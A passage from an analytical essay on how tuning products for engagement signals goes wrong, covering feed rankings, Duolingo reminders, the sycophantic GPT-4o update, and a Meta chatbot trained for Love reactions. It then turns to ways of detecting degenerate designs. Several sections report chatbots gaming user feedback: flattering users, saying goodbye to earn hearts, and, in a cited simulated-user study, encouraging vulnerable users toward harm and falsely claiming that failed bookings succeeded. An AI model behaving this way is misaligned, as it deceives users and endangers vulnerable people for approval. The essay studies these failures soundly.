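Lehman objects that inferring preferences from choices makes less sense as companies get better at designing products to influence those choices. He adds that personal growth is often uncomfortable, so an objective that rewards whatever people can keep doing will favour what is already familiar to them. If the product changes people's tastes, as in the simulated news site, it isn't clear whether their old or new tastes should count.

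A defender of engagement objectives could reply that people's considered wishes can also be mistaken. People may tell a researcher that they want less celebrity news because they feel they ought to, and then enjoy it with no regrets. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2, which forms the considered wishes, is right. This assumption seems reasonable for someone who scrolls until three in the morning and is miserable the next day, but less so for someone who feels vaguely guilty about watching comedies.

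Even in their model, the defence is partly correct. System 2 decides whether to visit, so a user who keeps returning must expect to gain something. But users would keep returning in all of the first four rows of the table, where utility ranges from 10 down to 1. Continued use is decent evidence that a product is better than nothing, but much weaker evidence of which of two designs is better, which is what a tuner uses engagement to decide.

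### Mistaken proxy or company interest?

A platform can choose a bad design even without the profit motive that people often blame. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform still chooses a design that gives them no benefit, because it treats session length as a measure of happiness.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would change the objective if it knew all the effects. Bing would, because poor search results were bad for its users and, before long, for Bing, so its analysts had good reason to look for a better metric. The same is true of the number-line game, which needs teachers to keep choosing it. In such cases, better measurement may be enough, because the company already wants to fix the problem.

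The puzzle game with the five-day gates is different, because the company wanted the extra payments that easier boards brought in. If some players regretted paying, the company would have little financial reason to act on a more accurate survey of their regret. Gilbert and colleagues note that a system can achieve exactly the goal its designers set and still harm users. They propose public documents called Reward Reports, which would state what a system optimises and why, so that regulators and courts could challenge the choice. Competition and users' control over their own settings could also put pressure on the company. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that regulators also need a model of users' inner conflicts, to know which practices to regulate.

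Many cases mix gains and losses. Bing (2013) described a test of adding extra links to advertisements to raise revenue per user without worsening key engagement metrics. Revenue rose, but user metrics got worse. Bing had measured both, so it still had to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Whether an engagement objective is wrong also depends on how long the company plans to keep the product. For the hypothetical app that gained 5% in use and lost 30% of its lifetime value, the tuning was a mistake if the owners plan to run the app for ten years. If they plan to sell it in three months based on its usage figures, the tuner did what they wanted, and a longer test would not change their minds.

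## What has engagement tuning done in feeds, notifications and chatbots?

Several large companies have tuned a product on one engagement signal, found problems with it and switched to another. Staff usually chose the signal, and software then ranked posts or trained a chatbot to score well on it. Of the cases below, the reminders from Duolingo, a language-learning app, most closely resemble the tuner in the submarine game. Much of the evidence comes from company announcements and leaked documents, so it is harder to check than the game experiments.

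### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

Until March 2012, YouTube recommended videos based on how many clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. The company announced that watch time would become the leading signal, although clicks would still count.

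Viewers click before seeing any of the video, so clicks mostly measure the appeal of the title and thumbnail. YouTube later gave the example of a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but clicks on one video after another of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each wrong video adds a click, just as each failed search at Bing added a query.

The new system aimed to lengthen the viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next. Some creators shortened their videos so viewers would finish more of them, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. In a post defending the change, YouTube warned both groups that these tactics might not work. Creators were adapting to the metric within months, which is the start of adversarial Goodhart, though fairly harmless here.

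Views on YouTube fell by 20% and watch time rose, both immediately. A tuner set to maximise clicks would have reversed the change. The rise in watch time shows that the system could increase the measure it was now tuned for, but it is weak evidence that viewers were better off. YouTube treated it as evidence that they were, reasoning that people who watch more must be happier with what they have found.

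YouTube also spent the years from 2012 to 2016 trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, according to Partnership on AI. In 2012 the figure was about 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so viewing had to grow about 7.5-fold. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports the company's statement that watch time grew by 50% a year after the switch, which would produce that much growth in five years. Some of the growth presumably came from a larger audience, and these figures don't separate that from the effect of the new signal.

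YouTube eventually found fault with watch time too. In the company's later account, someone who had spent over a decade building the recommendation system admits to having stayed up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. YouTube now surveys viewers and counts "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. Few people fill in the surveys, so a model predicts everyone else's ratings, and YouTube checks the model's accuracy against real answers kept out of the training data.

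Even a good rating can be misleading, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge the quality of news and information videos, and trains software to copy their judgements. It ranks videos that come close to breaking its rules lower in recommendations, whatever their ratings.

When YouTube made one of these corrections, demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on them. The post gives no details of the comparison, and YouTube has an interest in reporting that responsibility is good for business. If the figure is right, though, the recommender had been showing people videos that were bad even by its main measure, watch time.

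Outsiders now have a harder time knowing what YouTube's recommendation system maximises. Beaupré, a YouTube director, told the trade publication PPC Land that the weight on each signal varies between people and over time for the same person. Time spent may matter more on a television and likes more on a phone. In surveys, viewers have said they see the same recommendations too often, and YouTube has tried hard limits on repetition.

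### Facebook's five-point reactions

Facebook's ranking algorithm scored posts partly by how people interacted with them, and engineers set the weight of each kind of interaction. In 2017, they made an emoji reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" worth five likes, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising documents that the Washington Post had obtained, reports that Facebook thought an emoji reaction showed that the post had made a stronger impression, because choosing one takes an extra step.

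Giving one point for a like and five for an angry reaction favours divisive posts. In an invented example, one post gets 300 likes and 20 angry reactions, and another gets 100 likes and 80 angry reactions. The first has far more interactions, but it scores 400 points and the second scores 500. An employee asked at the time whether the weighting would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones.

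The following year, Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook's product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions", a goal that was meant to be better for people. Academic research had suggested that talking with friends online can improve well-being, whereas passive scrolling may harm it. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which posts they had found most meaningful, and trained a model to predict such interactions. It also accepted a related change to its video product that reduced time spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017.

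Facebook made the change to improve well-being, not simply to increase the time people spent on the platform, but it still needed a score to measure success. That score gave more weight to comments, shares and emoji reactions than to likes, according to *Why Facebook is filled with hate, anger, and conflict*, a commentary on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Angry arguments produce many comments, and the Journal concluded from internal memos that the platform had become angrier. Partnership on AI points out that Facebook never published an evaluation of how the change affected well-being.

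In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff could demote bad posts by halving their scores, but some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

Facebook finally set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and according to one document, users were just as active as before. This is the most informative evidence in the story because it compares the feed with and without the weight, but it is second-hand, and there are no published figures for the size of the effect.

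Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that coverage of the documents had left out the other emoji. People clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so love received about 25 times as much of the extra weight. This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook had built a formula for spreading anger, but the algorithm scores each post separately. A post that makes everyone angry gets its boost from anger, regardless of how many people click "love" on other posts, and the results at zero weight suggest that the boost mattered.

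The weight of five was a human guess, and nobody had to check its effect on overall activity before adopting it. An automated tuner that maximised activity would not have favoured five over zero if activity really was the same at both. A tuner that maximised the number of reactions might have gone higher than five. The choice of metric probably mattered more here than whether a person or a program set the weight.

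### What Twitter's ranking selected

Users of Twitter, now X, could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and one that showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. In April 2023, the ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

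Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked whether people also preferred what the engagement-tuned feed showed them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen in each feed, covering the page while it did so. Participants then rated all the tweets, which mixed the two feeds in random order.

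This design gets round a common problem. Angry posts tend to get a lot of engagement, but that could simply be because people follow angry accounts. Here each person's chronological feed already reflected the accounts they had chosen, so a difference between the feeds came from the ranking. These are some of the differences, in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
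|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards the other political side (both +0.24), and readers felt worse about that side after reading them (−0.17).

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring the true objective. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average political tweet from the ranked feed would be less welcome than about 57% of the political tweets in the chronological one. The difference is modest, but the ranking had selected those tweets for the user from everything available, and users still rated them lower than the latest political tweets.

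Users slightly preferred the ranked feed for tweets overall. The algorithm was presumably finding non-political tweets that people liked, and the average across all topics hid its failure on political ones. Milli and colleagues had also expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its algorithms by whether users came back. Users reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

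To see what a different objective might do, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, including insults aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, because people were happy to keep seeing it. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without cutting the other side's tweets in this way. The experiment is only a rough guide to what a platform could do, because it had so few tweets to choose from and half of them had already been selected for engagement.

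The study measured reactions to individual tweets, which may fade. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues that tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. Between two weeks and three months after it began, the experiment found no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side. The two findings are compatible, since a tweet can annoy someone without changing their politics. An experiment that changes the feed for only some users also can't detect a slower effect, in which writers learn what the algorithm rewards and posts become angrier in everyone's feed, including chronological feeds.

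The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). They also rated every tweet they were shown, including any they would normally have scrolled past. The results are good evidence of what the ranking selected in early 2023 but much weaker evidence of its lasting effects.

### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo sends its users a daily reminder to practise. Writers prepare the messages, and the app used to pick one at random. Around 2019, its engineers began using a bandit algorithm to choose the message, which they trained on about 200 million past reminders. Duolingo says that the data record whether each user "converted" within two hours of the reminder, and that the algorithm's reward is a completed lesson.

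Some Duolingo reminders suit only certain learners, such as those with a streak (an unbroken run of days practised) to protect. People with long streaks will often do a lesson whatever the message, so a standard bandit algorithm would have overrated the reminders sent to them. Suppose a streak reminder is followed by a lesson 60% of the time, but the same people would do one 59% of the time after any other message. A reminder for beginners is followed by a lesson 12% of the time, compared with 8% for other messages to beginners. A tuner that compared 60% with 12% would choose the streak reminder, although it adds one percentage point and the beginner reminder adds four. Duolingo's algorithm compares each reminder only with others sent to the same kind of learner.

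The other problem is repetition. A bandit finds the best arm and keeps using it, but the data confirmed that a reminder works best when it is new to the learner. The engineers therefore demoted recently seen messages, with a penalty that shrinks along the same forgetting curve that the app uses for vocabulary. In a simple version, the score would be

adjusted score = normal score − penalty × 0.5^(days since last seen / half-life)

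In an example with invented numbers, a reminder has a normal score of 10 and a penalty of 6 that halves every seven days after the learner sees it. After one day its score is about 4.6, so an unseen reminder with a score of 8 would be sent instead. The first reminder's score would take about 11 days to pass 8. In the title of Yancey and Settles (2020), *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, a message is "sleeping" when it doesn't apply to the learner and "recovering" while its novelty returns.

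Duolingo's bandit algorithm, which chose the wording of reminders, raised the number of daily users by 0.5%. Duolingo says it was especially good at bringing back new learners. A gain of this size is typical for a mature product, and changing the wording of a reminder was unlikely to do much more.

A completed lesson is also a better proxy than most in this section, since people install the app to do lessons. But completing lessons isn't the same as learning a language. A learner who rushes through the easiest lesson to protect a streak counts as much as one who studies something difficult. Duolingo jokes in its article that most people have felt guilty about swiping a reminder away, and the bandit would favour a message that gets people to do a lesson by making them feel guilty as readily as one that encourages them. This evidence doesn't show reward hacking, but a rise in daily users couldn't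 rule it out either.

The two-hour window is also short. If a nagging message prompts a learner to do a lesson today but turn off notifications next week, the reward includes only the lesson. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues worked on this problem at Twitter, where sending too many notifications could lead people to disable them. They used reinforcement learning to decide when to send one, and a live experiment showed better user retention. Retention reflects some of the delayed harm of annoying people, but it doesn't show whether the interruption was worth having.

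### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A feed or reminder system chooses among things people have written. Training a chatbot on user feedback changes what the product itself writes, so there are many more ways to please the user.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

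OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights affect what the model learns. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

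OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding a new signal can do this without changing the old ones. For example, if the main signal makes up 60% of the total reward and a new signal takes a quarter of the total, the main signal's share falls to 45%. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

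Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model found no problem, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests and launched it.

The A/B tests were unlikely to catch this fault because they measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to improve. Agreeing with people to win their approval made the model worse, but it would also raise the model's score on that measure. The testers' unease was the only evidence independent of the user signals used to train and test the model.

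The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response to what it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

The company's two statements explain the failure a little differently. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier one, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The later one gives an early assessment that several changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed. The evidence better supports a lesson about the decision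 to launch, in which OpenAI gave favourable engagement data more weight than a correct human judgement.

### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has published an experiment that varies only the weight on user feedback, a comparison missing from the OpenAI case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply.

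They chose this signal partly because it correlated with return visits. When the share of replies that a new user gave a heart on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who send hearts to a chatbot may have been more likely to return anyway.

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a Love reaction, so Han and colleagues first trained a model on a million examples to predict Love reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. But none of those versions had been trained on the predictions, and a proxy can be accurate until something starts to maximise it, as in the ten-unit game.

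They then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to Love. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users, whom Meta had assigned to it at random.

| Version | Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
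| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the chatbot began to say goodbye. When one user greeted it, it replied with a goodbye. When another typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye each time. This is causal Goodhart, since people had sent hearts because a pleasant conversation was over, and ending a conversation early doesn't make it pleasant.

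The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase. It amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies, and the aggressive version produced about 20,800 extra replies with "bye" in them. If each of those had double the usual one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest probably came from a tone that Han and colleagues describe as more positive and "bubbly". The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

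Whether the cheerful tone is itself reward hacking is harder to say. Some people like a cheerful chatbot, and the hearts are evidence of that. But the helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the safety score also got worse, partly because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused a request. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that helpfulness and safety held up. That is a reasonable description of the moderate version's helpfulness, but not of the aggressive version's. (The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on the judgements of paid annotators, so it is a proxy as well.)

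The aggressive version raised the rate of Love reactions from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies. An expected gain in return visits had helped to justify the signal, but even if Love reactions do cause people to come back, their correlation with retention implies that this rise would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. The result for the moderate version is uncertain, because its p-value is 0.034 and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

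Both chatbot versions tuned for Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, although people often worry that a chatbot tuned for engagement will try to keep them talking. A chatbot tuned for conversation length would probably have asked more. The side effects depend on the signal used for tuning, so knowing only that a chatbot was "optimised for engagement" isn't enough to predict them.

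### Training on simulated users

Meta's experiment reported average effects, which can hide serious harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for such harm, using language models to simulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with the simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on that feedback.

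Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four of their settings:

- *Therapy.* Users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- *Booking.* The tool for booking tickets returned an error that users could not see. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
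- *Politics.* The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then changed the setting so that only 2% of users rewarded bad advice and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups by details of their background. It gave the majority good advice and encouraged the vulnerable minority to harm themselves.

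A hypothetical example shows how training can lead a chatbot to give harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 50% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 20% and 90%. Giving everyone good advice scores 79.4% overall, and giving everyone harmful encouragement scores 21.4%. The highest score, 80.2%, comes from giving ordinary users good advice and vulnerable users harmful encouragement. An A/B test would show this as an improvement of about 1% over good advice for everyone, which is larger than the gains reported for Duolingo and YouTube's agents.

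Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently from the original. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model's false claims about failed bookings, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example with a question about whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users might never suspect such a remark, though they would eventually discover a false booking.

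The feedback came from language models instructed how to react, so the experiments can't show how often real people reward harmful answers. Testing real users would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. They found similar behaviour when they trained Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week when OpenAI withdrew its update, and 2% of them would have been ten million people.

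## How can a degenerate design be detected?

Williams and colleagues could find the harm to 2% of their users because they had simulated the users and knew which ones were vulnerable. A team with a live product has only a winning design and a high score, but it can still look for signs that the design is degenerate. The easiest checks reuse data the tuner has already collected. Checks that measure more directly whether the product serves its purpose take more work, because someone has to test or observe users.

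### Winners at the edge of the design space

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning machine-learning models, recommends plotting every tested configuration's score against each parameter. If the best configurations cluster at one end of a parameter's range, it recommends treating the range as suspect and widening it.

That advice makes sense when the score is a model's error rate, but it could make a product worse. In the number-line game, a wider range would have let a tuner continue past the 40% target towards one that nobody can miss. Before widening the range, a team should describe the design just beyond its edge. If that design sounds absurd but would probably score even higher, the proxy fails to measure something that matters.

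A setting at the edge of its range can be a sign of a degenerate design, but it doesn't prove it, because some settings belong at their limit, such as the delay before a page loads. With many settings, some are also likely to land near an edge by chance. If a tuner picked values for 20 settings at random, there would be an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one was in the top or bottom 5% of its range.

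Bayesian optimisation can itself favour designs at the edges of the search space. Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, explain that the model is usually most uncertain there because fewer tested designs lie nearby, so a rule that rewards uncertainty tests edge designs early. In their tests with three parameters and strong exploration, the corners made up 2.5% of the space but received 60% of the first five trials after the starting set, while the interior made up 35% and received 2%. When the best design was in the interior, the standard rule got near it in only 19% of runs, compared with 50–69% for three modified rules. A tuner may therefore return an edge design because it tested very few designs elsewhere, and a few extra trials in the middle would help to show whether this happened.

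The check also misses degenerate designs that fall inside the range. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the design that left users with no benefit had less than the maximum moreishness. If an agent writes its own code, there may also be no list of ranges to plot.

### Other measures of engagement

The team can next rank the same designs by other measures of use. In the number-line game, one mode ranked highest by time and another by number of estimates. Measures also conflict in live products. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two tests on a Chinese video platform in which seven-day retention rose by 0.67% and 0.36% while viewing time fell. A tuner set to maximise viewing time would have rejected the change. One plausible explanation is that people wasted less time on videos they didn't want, but a team would have to investigate to find out.

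Even a single measure can appear to improve or worsen depending on how the analyst averages it. Suppose one person opens an app 90 times a day and ten others open it once each. An update cuts the loading time from two seconds to one for the heavy user and raises it to four for everyone else. The average over all 100 openings falls to 1.3 seconds, while the average over the 11 people rises to 3.7. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) compared the two kinds of average for 8,338 performance metrics in 152 A/B tests at Snapchat and found inconsistent results for about 10% of them.

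Disagreement between measures is a good reason to investigate, but agreement is much less informative because measures of engagement can share a fault. For example, the bug at Bing made search results worse, yet both queries and revenue rose.

### Guardrails and the drop that isn't significant

Even when a design does no harm, its guardrail metrics move a little by chance, so someone has to decide how large a drop is too large. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses. For each guardrail, the team chooses a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest drop it would tolerate. It launches a change only if:

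- at least one success metric has significantly improved;
- for every guardrail, the data rule out a drop larger than the margin;
- no metric has significantly worsened;
- checks on the experiment itself, such as whether the groups are the intended sizes, find no problem.

The margin condition is needed because "no significant drop" is a weak result. Suppose a new design appears to lower the share of children who finish a lesson by 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 0.3. The drop isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the design fails if the margin is 1 point, because the interval also includes a fall of 1.5. A smaller experiment would have a wider interval, so a team that looks only for significant drops can pass almost any design by testing very few people. A margin prevents this because the wider interval would extend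 past it.

Requiring a design to pass every guardrail can block many harmless designs. If there are ten independent guardrails and each test has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless design, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by increasing the power of each test. For an 80% chance overall, each test needs about 98% power, which takes a little over twice as many users. The extra guardrails don't require a stricter significance threshold, however. As *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) also argues, a design that falsely passes one guardrail must still meet the other conditions for launch.

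The margin depends on how much harm the company is willing to risk, so statistics can't supply it. Spotify advises new teams to begin by looking for clear drops and to choose margins later. It also sets compulsory guardrails for each shared part of its app. On the mobile home screen alone, 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025. At that pace, tiny losses add up. If 50 launches each lower a metric by 0.1%, the total loss is about 5%, although no single drop looks alarming.

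*Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that a central board declare how much expected loss it will accept from launches with no clear effect. A simple version of expected loss mirrors expected improvement. It averages the possible drops, weighted by their probability, and counts any rise as zero. If two experiments both estimate no change, but one has a standard error of 0.2 points and the other of 1 point, their expected losses are about 0.08 and 0.4 points. The board would be more likely to block the second, so teams would gain nothing by running noisy tests.

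The company must also decide what happens when a guardrail fails. According to InfoQ (2021), Airbnb's system escalates drops larger than a set threshold and has separate guardrails for statistical power and significant declines. *AgentX* (2026) describes agents that revise a live recommender system, in which a change that fails a guardrail goes to a person for review instead of being discarded automatically. Review can save a good design from a noisy result, but a hurried reviewer can also approve a bad one. Each experiment in that system is checked mainly against the guardrails of its own business area, plus a few shared stability metrics. A shopping experiment could therefore draw people away from the video feed without setting off an alarm, unless the effect showed up in one of the shared metrics.

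Guardrails can protect only what they measure. For example, a number-line game with a target that every attempt hits could pass every guardrail for crashes, loading time and return visits.

### Holdouts and slow harm

Some harm takes longer to appear than a launch test lasts. To look for it, a company can keep a random group of users on the older design for months or years, and compare them with everyone else. The main difficulty is the number of users this takes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

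users per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the normal retention rate and d is the change to detect. If 40% of users normally stay and the new design cuts that to 39.6%, each group needs about 16 × 0.24 / 0.004² = 240,000 users. Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many. If many millions of people have the new design, the holdout itself can be about half the size, or 120,000. Even that is far beyond most educational games, and more than all the sessions in the larger number-line experiment.

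Running the test longer doesn't always make up for a lack of users. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval for the percentage change did not narrow as the experiment continued.

Most industry experts seem to think that short tests usually show the right direction of a long-run effect, so a long holdout may not be worth the trouble. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom did not consider reversals between short-run and long-run effects a common problem. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

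The exceptions are a worry, though, because they are the kinds of change that an engagement tuner would tend to select. The experts named changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. For example, Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. In both cases, a tuner that used only data from the first few weeks would have chosen the worse feed.

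*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically how even a test of retention can mislead. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one keen user and one casual user join an app each month. Keen users have a 90% chance of staying for another month and casual users 50%, so in the long run the app has ten keen users and two casual ones. An update changes these rates to 88% and 64%. In the first month, the app keeps 10.08 of its 12 users on average, compared with 10 before, so the update appears to succeed. But the extra keen users it loses would have stayed much longer than the extra casual users it keeps, so the effect reverses over time. The number of users falls below 12 in the fourth month and eventually settles at about 11.1, which is 7% lower than before.

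A holdout can detect this if the company also assigns new users to it at random. However, *SQR* (2018) observes that most holdouts run for a long time and end without anyone learning anything, and it advises starting one only with a clear question. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies often keep changing the product while a holdout runs. A bad result then does not show which change caused it.

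The holdout should also be separate from the tuner. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (Rafferty, Ying and Williams, 2019) found in simulations that experiments run by a bandit algorithm needed at least twice as many participants for acceptable statistical power. They also produced more false positives, especially when stronger and weaker students tended to arrive at different times. A fixed random group avoids both problems.

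Finally, these long-run studies mostly track business outcomes such as daily active users, and regretted use counts towards those too.

### Plotting the purpose against the proxy

Each time the tuner adopts a new design, the team can give a random sample of its users a direct test of the purpose. For the number-line game, this could be a short estimation test before and after play, without stars or explosions. For a feed, it could be a survey about whether the time was well spent. The team then makes a graph with the proxy along the bottom and the test result up the side, and joins the points in the order the tuner adopted the designs. These results are invented:

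| Design | Average play time | Gain on the learning test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 seconds | 3.0 points |
| First change | 66 seconds | 3.6 points |
| Second change | 74 seconds | 3.7 points |
| Third change | 85 seconds | 3.1 points |
| Fourth change | 97 seconds | 2.2 points |

The line on the graph rises, flattens and then falls. If children's gains have a standard deviation of 10 points and the team tests 1,100 children per design, each average has a standard error of about 0.3. The fall after the third change is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. By the fourth change, the fall from the peak is 3.5 times that standard error, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The team would probably notice the fall one change late, but could still go back to the design it had after the second change.

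The tests need to be close together, because the true score can fall as abruptly as it did for Pan and colleagues. A team that tested only every tenth design might not see the fall until well afterwards. The sample must also include children who quit early, or a design could seem to teach well because it drove weaker children away. The test results must stay out of the tuner's score, because the test becomes another proxy once the tuner can raise its result directly.

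Where a test is impractical, trained people can judge whether users got what they came for. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, describe how Microsoft does this for search. A search page that answers a question directly may get no clicks, so counting clicks penalises it. At least two judgements per item, made from activity records and videos of complete search sessions, determined whether each search had succeeded. Of the 1,895 searches without a click, 53.2% had succeeded, while 6.5% of the 5,009 with a click had failed. (The sample deliberately contained extra difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for ordinary searches.)

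Microsoft then trained a model to predict the judgements from behaviour so it could score live experiments. In one experiment, clicks rose, but the model predicted fewer successful searches without a click, and the overall success rate did not improve significantly. The team investigated further before deciding, whereas a tuner that maximised clicks would have kept the change.

The model's balanced accuracy was only 75% overall and 68% for searches without a click, where guessing scores 50%. Hwang and colleagues also compared the model with return visits in 12 experiments. The two agreed in seven and disagreed in one, and the model's result was inconclusive in the other four. Return visits are themselves a measure of engagement, which the model is meant to improve on, so the comparison can't show which was right when they disagreed. The judges also inferred success from what they saw, without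 anyone asking the searchers whether they had succeeded.

### Watching people use the winner

Playtesting is often the quickest way to catch an absurd design. Someone who watches a few children play the number-line game with an enormous target will soon notice one of them clicking the middle every time.

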